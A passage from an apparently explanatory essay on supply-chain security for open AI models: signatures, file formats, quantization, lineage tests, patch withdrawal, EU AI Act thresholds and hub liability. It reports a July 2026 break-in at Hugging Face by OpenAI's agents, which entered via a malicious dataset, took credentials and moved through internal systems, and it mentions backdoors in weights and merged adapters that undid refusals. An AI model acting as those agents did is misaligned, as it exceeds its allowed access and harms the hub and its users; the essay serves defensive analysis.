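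A Google case study from OpenSSF suggests that hubs could sign each model during upload, verify the signature automatically and display a "signed" label. That would cover contributors who never install a signing program. The label would show only that the file came through a particular account, so a hub would have to keep people from reading it as a safety rating.

### File formats and what they leave open

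Some model formats store program objects as well as numbers, and loading such a file can run commands. Google (2025) lists this among the risks of saved models. The safetensors format avoids this risk because its files contain only a header, which gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves.

Changing to safetensors removes only the risk that loading the weights file will run malicious code. The repository may still include a loading script, a chat template or a configuration file that other software treats as instructions. A backdoor learned in training also survives the change, because it is stored as ordinary numbers in the weights.

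*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found that 2,562 Hugging Face repositories, 6.98% of those examined, matched at least one rule in YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns. Most matches were for particular file types or checks for virtual machines, so 6.98% is not an estimate of how many repositories contain malware.

### Why a signature doesn't survive conversion

Many people run a quantized copy of a model, which stores each weight in fewer bits. The publisher may have signed the original, but someone else often makes the smaller copy, and every byte of the weights can change.

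In principle, a user could repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Volunteers already do this for ordinary software, and over 96% of packages for Debian, a version of Linux, produce identical files when rebuilt. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None recorded enough information to repeat the conversion exactly. For 148, the original weights and any calibration data seemed to be available, but not the conversion program's settings.

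Those settings matter because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps two digits and calculates 1.1 × 1.3 + 0.03. If it rounds after multiplying, 1.43 becomes 1.4, and the final result is 1.4. If it rounds only at the end, 1.46 becomes 1.5. Compilers for different processors make different choices about when to round, so two conversions can produce different files even if nobody tampered with either.

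Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. With only the published information, they reproduced one exactly. After they supplied the rounding setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven on one type of processor. Publishers could therefore make more of their files reproducible by recording these details. Fixing the rounding setting had no measurable effect on quality in their test.

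A successful rebuild shows only that the conversion was faithful. If the original weights contained a backdoor, the copy would match perfectly.

### Inferring ancestry from weights

Most model makers don't declare what they built on. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Of these, 29.6% had a base-model label and 7.1% named their training datasets. Lineage tests are meant to recover some of the missing information.

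Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare products of weight matrices. In each block of a model, an input matrix feeds an output matrix, and their product M has d rows and d columns. Training gives all such models a similar pattern along the diagonal of M, so the test subtracts its average:

R = M − (tr(M) / d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries and I is the identity matrix. The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between the R matrices of two models. It is close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for models with separate origins. Reordering a block's internal units to hide its origin changes both matrices but not their product, so the score stays the same.

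The score separated all 21 related pairs of small language models from all 24 unrelated pairs. Some of the related models had a merged LoRA adapter. The score also correctly classified ten public models, three related to LLaMA-2 and seven unrelated to it. With only seven unrelated models, though, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 35%. The score doesn't show which of two related models came first.

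Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, built a tool that identifies a model's parent by sampling 100 to 300 MB of the model, without downloading the rest. It found the right parent for all 13 test models and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Even if those comparisons were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 3%. The tool checks each model against 37 possible ancestors, so with a 1% false-alarm rate per comparison and independent errors, a model trained from scratch would have a 31% chance of matching at least one of them.

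Other tests address narrower claims. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.977 for rejecting false claims of descent among Llama 3 models. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) looks for one registered adapter in a sum of several, and its difficult comparisons are adapters trained separately for the same task. A pool that kept a copy of a withdrawn adapter could use such a test to search for it in merged adapters.

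Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that someone can evade three of their tool's four measurements by rearranging a model's weights. Weight comparisons also can't detect that a model learned from another model's answers, which is how subliminal learning passes on traits. If both models started from the same base, the test would find the base but not the adapter that shaped the answers.

### Inferring ancestry from outputs

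Someone who can only send requests to a model has to judge its origin from its outputs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the fact that models remember recent training examples better than early ones. A developer who suspects that another model was derived from theirs checks whether its output reflects the order of their own model's training examples. That order is random, so if the models are unrelated, it would match the output better than 99 other random orders only 1% of the time. The developer can therefore set the false-positive rate in advance, but needs the original training order to run the test.

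*Stemma* (2026) needs the known model's token probabilities but only text from the suspect model. It assumes that the suspect model's operator hasn't altered answers to evade the test, which is an unreliable assumption in a dispute.

Differences in how companies run a model can also cause errors in output tests. *KBF* (2026) cites a study of 34 pairs of services that supplied the same model. In ten pairs, the two services' outputs differed from each other more than the outputs of different models did. The paper also lists several tests whose decision rules set no limit on false positives. A registry should treat a match from one of these tests as a reason to investigate, not to accuse anyone.

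### When the right name belongs to the wrong person

A signature identifies an account, and the person who controls the account can change. If an owner deletes an account and the site lets someone else register the name, old links may lead to the new owner's files. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills exposed to this takeover. Email identities have a similar weakness, since someone who buys an expired domain might be able to log in with a former publisher's address.

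Abandoned repositories are a less noticeable problem. The files may still be correct, but nobody receives fault reports or publishes corrections. A signature from 2024 can remain valid even after the signer has stopped maintaining the adapter.

Large publishers have more accounts to protect. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* found that any member of a Hugging Face organization with write access could change any of its models, so one stolen account could be enough to alter an adapter. If the thief can also log in to Sigstore as that member, the altered adapter will have a valid signature. Sigstore's public log would record the signing, but the publisher would notice only if it was watching the log.

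### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents tested custody at the hub itself. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents they were when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). According to the disclosure, the agents got in through a malicious dataset, which exploited a loader that could run code and a flaw in how the hub's software processed a configuration file. They then took cloud and cluster credentials and moved through several internal systems.

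Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets. It replaced the stolen credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach (2026) adds that the agents reached some of the company's source-code repositories. He notes that finding no unauthorized change in released software doesn't prove that the agents couldn't have made one. OpenAI (2026) said it was working with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to confirm what its models had done.

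Most users had to rely on these investigations. A user with a hash from before the attack could have compared it with the current file's hash. A hash displayed by the hub after the attack would have been weaker evidence, because someone who could replace the file might also have been able to replace the hash. Signatures that publishers make on their own computers would give users a check that doesn't depend on the hub. If the hub signs everything, an intruder who reaches its signing system could sign altered files.

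### Withdrawing a patch

If a thief signs with a stolen account, the owner can recover the account and stop further signing. But the thief's earlier signatures can still pass a check, because the log shows that the certificate was valid when the thief used it. An adapter that its maker signed in good faith and later found to be faulty can also still pass.

A pool therefore also needs a list of withdrawn hashes, and users' software has to check it before loading a patch. This would block exact copies wherever people had stored them, but it would miss a copy with a single changed number, because its hash would be different.

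When a patch Δ is merged into weights W, the hash of the merged weights W′ = W + Δ has no recognizable connection with the hash of Δ. If the patch is later withdrawn, it may still influence every answer the merged model gives, but a search for its hash will find nothing. Only a record of the merge, or a lineage test sensitive enough to detect Δ, would show that the model contains the patch.

### One adapter with three parents

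Suppose that a contributor makes an adapter for a tax office by combining an adapter for tax knowledge, one for plain writing and one for using forms:

Δ = 0.4Δ₁ + 0.3Δ₂ + 0.3Δ₃

A complete record would include the hashes of the base model, the three parents and the result. It would also include the merging program and its version, the method, the three strengths, and the random seed if the method discards some changes at random. The contributor would sign the whole record. Anyone with the parents could then repeat the merge and compare hashes, so the merge would be easier to verify than any of the training.

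The first gap is in the records of what the parent adapters were trained on. If adapter makers named their datasets as often as model makers in general do, and did so independently, only about one three-parent merge in 2,800 would have datasets named for all three parents. Even a complete list of datasets might not show that the writing adapter was trained on answers from a model with another patch loaded.

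The second gap appears if the record gives the parents' names instead of their hashes, because a maker may since have replaced the file under the same name. Aharon and colleagues published fingerprints of the exact adapters they merged for this reason. They also point out that including their empty adapter in a merge of four would in effect have made it a merge of three, so a record can list the parts accurately and still give a false impression of what they contribute.

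The chain breaks completely when a stranger merges the tax adapter into its base model, quantizes the result and uploads it under a new name. The stranger can sign the new file, but no earlier signature covers it. If the writing adapter were later withdrawn, people using the new file would probably not find out.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can recover part of a lost merge record. It represents the merged model's sampled weights as a mixture of its possible parents':

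y ≈ Σ_i α_i x_i, with Σ_i α_i = 1

The parent models are all close to their common base, so the tool subtracts the base and fits the differences. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three complete models, the tool estimated merge strengths of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Monarch-7B's maker had published strengths of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30.

The tool still labelled the result ambiguous. Two of the parents were very similar, and the merging method had added random noise, so the mixture fitted only 22% better than the best single parent. The tool requires 30% to call a model a merge, to avoid falsely accusing someone who made an ordinary fine-tune. It also needs a list of possible parents. When the list for a descendant of Monarch-7B left out the true parent, the tool assigned a weight of 0.44 to a grandparent.

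### Who counts as the provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document it, among other duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the law firm Freshfields explains, the limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. Training an adapter for an 8.2-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would then take

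6 × 8.2 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is about 1/68,000 of the lower limit. The adapter's maker would need about 680 billion tokens to reach it. The tax adapter's three parent adapters would also fall far below the threshold, and so would the merge, which involves no training.

A modifier who did cross that threshold would have limited duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists them as documentation, a summary of the training data and a copyright policy, each covering only the modification. Modifiers of systemic-risk models, however, would have to meet all the obligations for such models and notify the Commission. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the guidelines treat the original developer's own later fine-tuning as part of the same model's lifecycle, so it doesn't create a new model.

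Slaughter and May, another law firm, describes exceeding the compute limit as an indication that a change has significantly affected a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is a poor guide to the risk from patches, since merging two small adapters undid many of a model's refusals in Ding's experiments. A regulator might argue that such a change is significant regardless of the compute used, but the Commission's FAQ gives little support for that reading.

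The Commission set the limit high because, a spokesperson told The Stack, businesses making small modifications should not carry all the obligations of a model's developer. That seems right for most adapters, since the maker of a patch for writing recipes, for example, cannot document the whole model. But it means nobody in the tax adapter's chain takes on a provider's duties for what the patches changed.

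A pool that organizes joint development could count as the model's provider. Freshfields explains that when several parties build a general-purpose model together, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it can be the group itself. That rule fits a community that trains and releases its own model better than one that only hosts separate patches for someone else's model.

### Whether hubs should be liable

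Hubs' terms of use generally make uploaders responsible for their files and offer downloads without a warranty. The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosting services from liability for illegal content they don't know about, as long as they act quickly once they do. These rules were written for posts and files that someone can recognize as illegal by looking at them. An adapter that covertly biases a model toward one company's products might not be recognizable by inspection, and it might not be illegal.

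One argument for making hubs liable is that an uploader may be anonymous or impossible to sue, while the hub controls accounts, storage and removal. The hub also chooses what to promote, and both the fake Privacy Filter and the malicious skills on skills.sh appeared on trending lists. A hub that had to pay for some of the resulting harm would have more reason to check files before recommending them.

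The main objection to making a hub liable for all harm from its files is that it can't detect every harmful one. No available test can rule out a learned backdoor, and a hub with millions of repositories can't investigate each one closely. A hub with that liability might accept files only from large companies. People who make patches for languages with few speakers or for rare jobs would then lose their main place to share them, and some would move to sites with fewer checks.

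Liability for specific failures would avoid much of that problem. A hub can reasonably be held liable for ignoring a credible report, letting a stranger take over a known publisher's name, or failing to tell downloaders it can identify that a patch was withdrawn. It has far less control over an undisclosed trigger in weights that passed every test it could run. The proper defendant in that case is the person who planted the trigger, if anyone can find them, and the company that used the patch is responsible for deploying it where a hidden fault could do serious harm.
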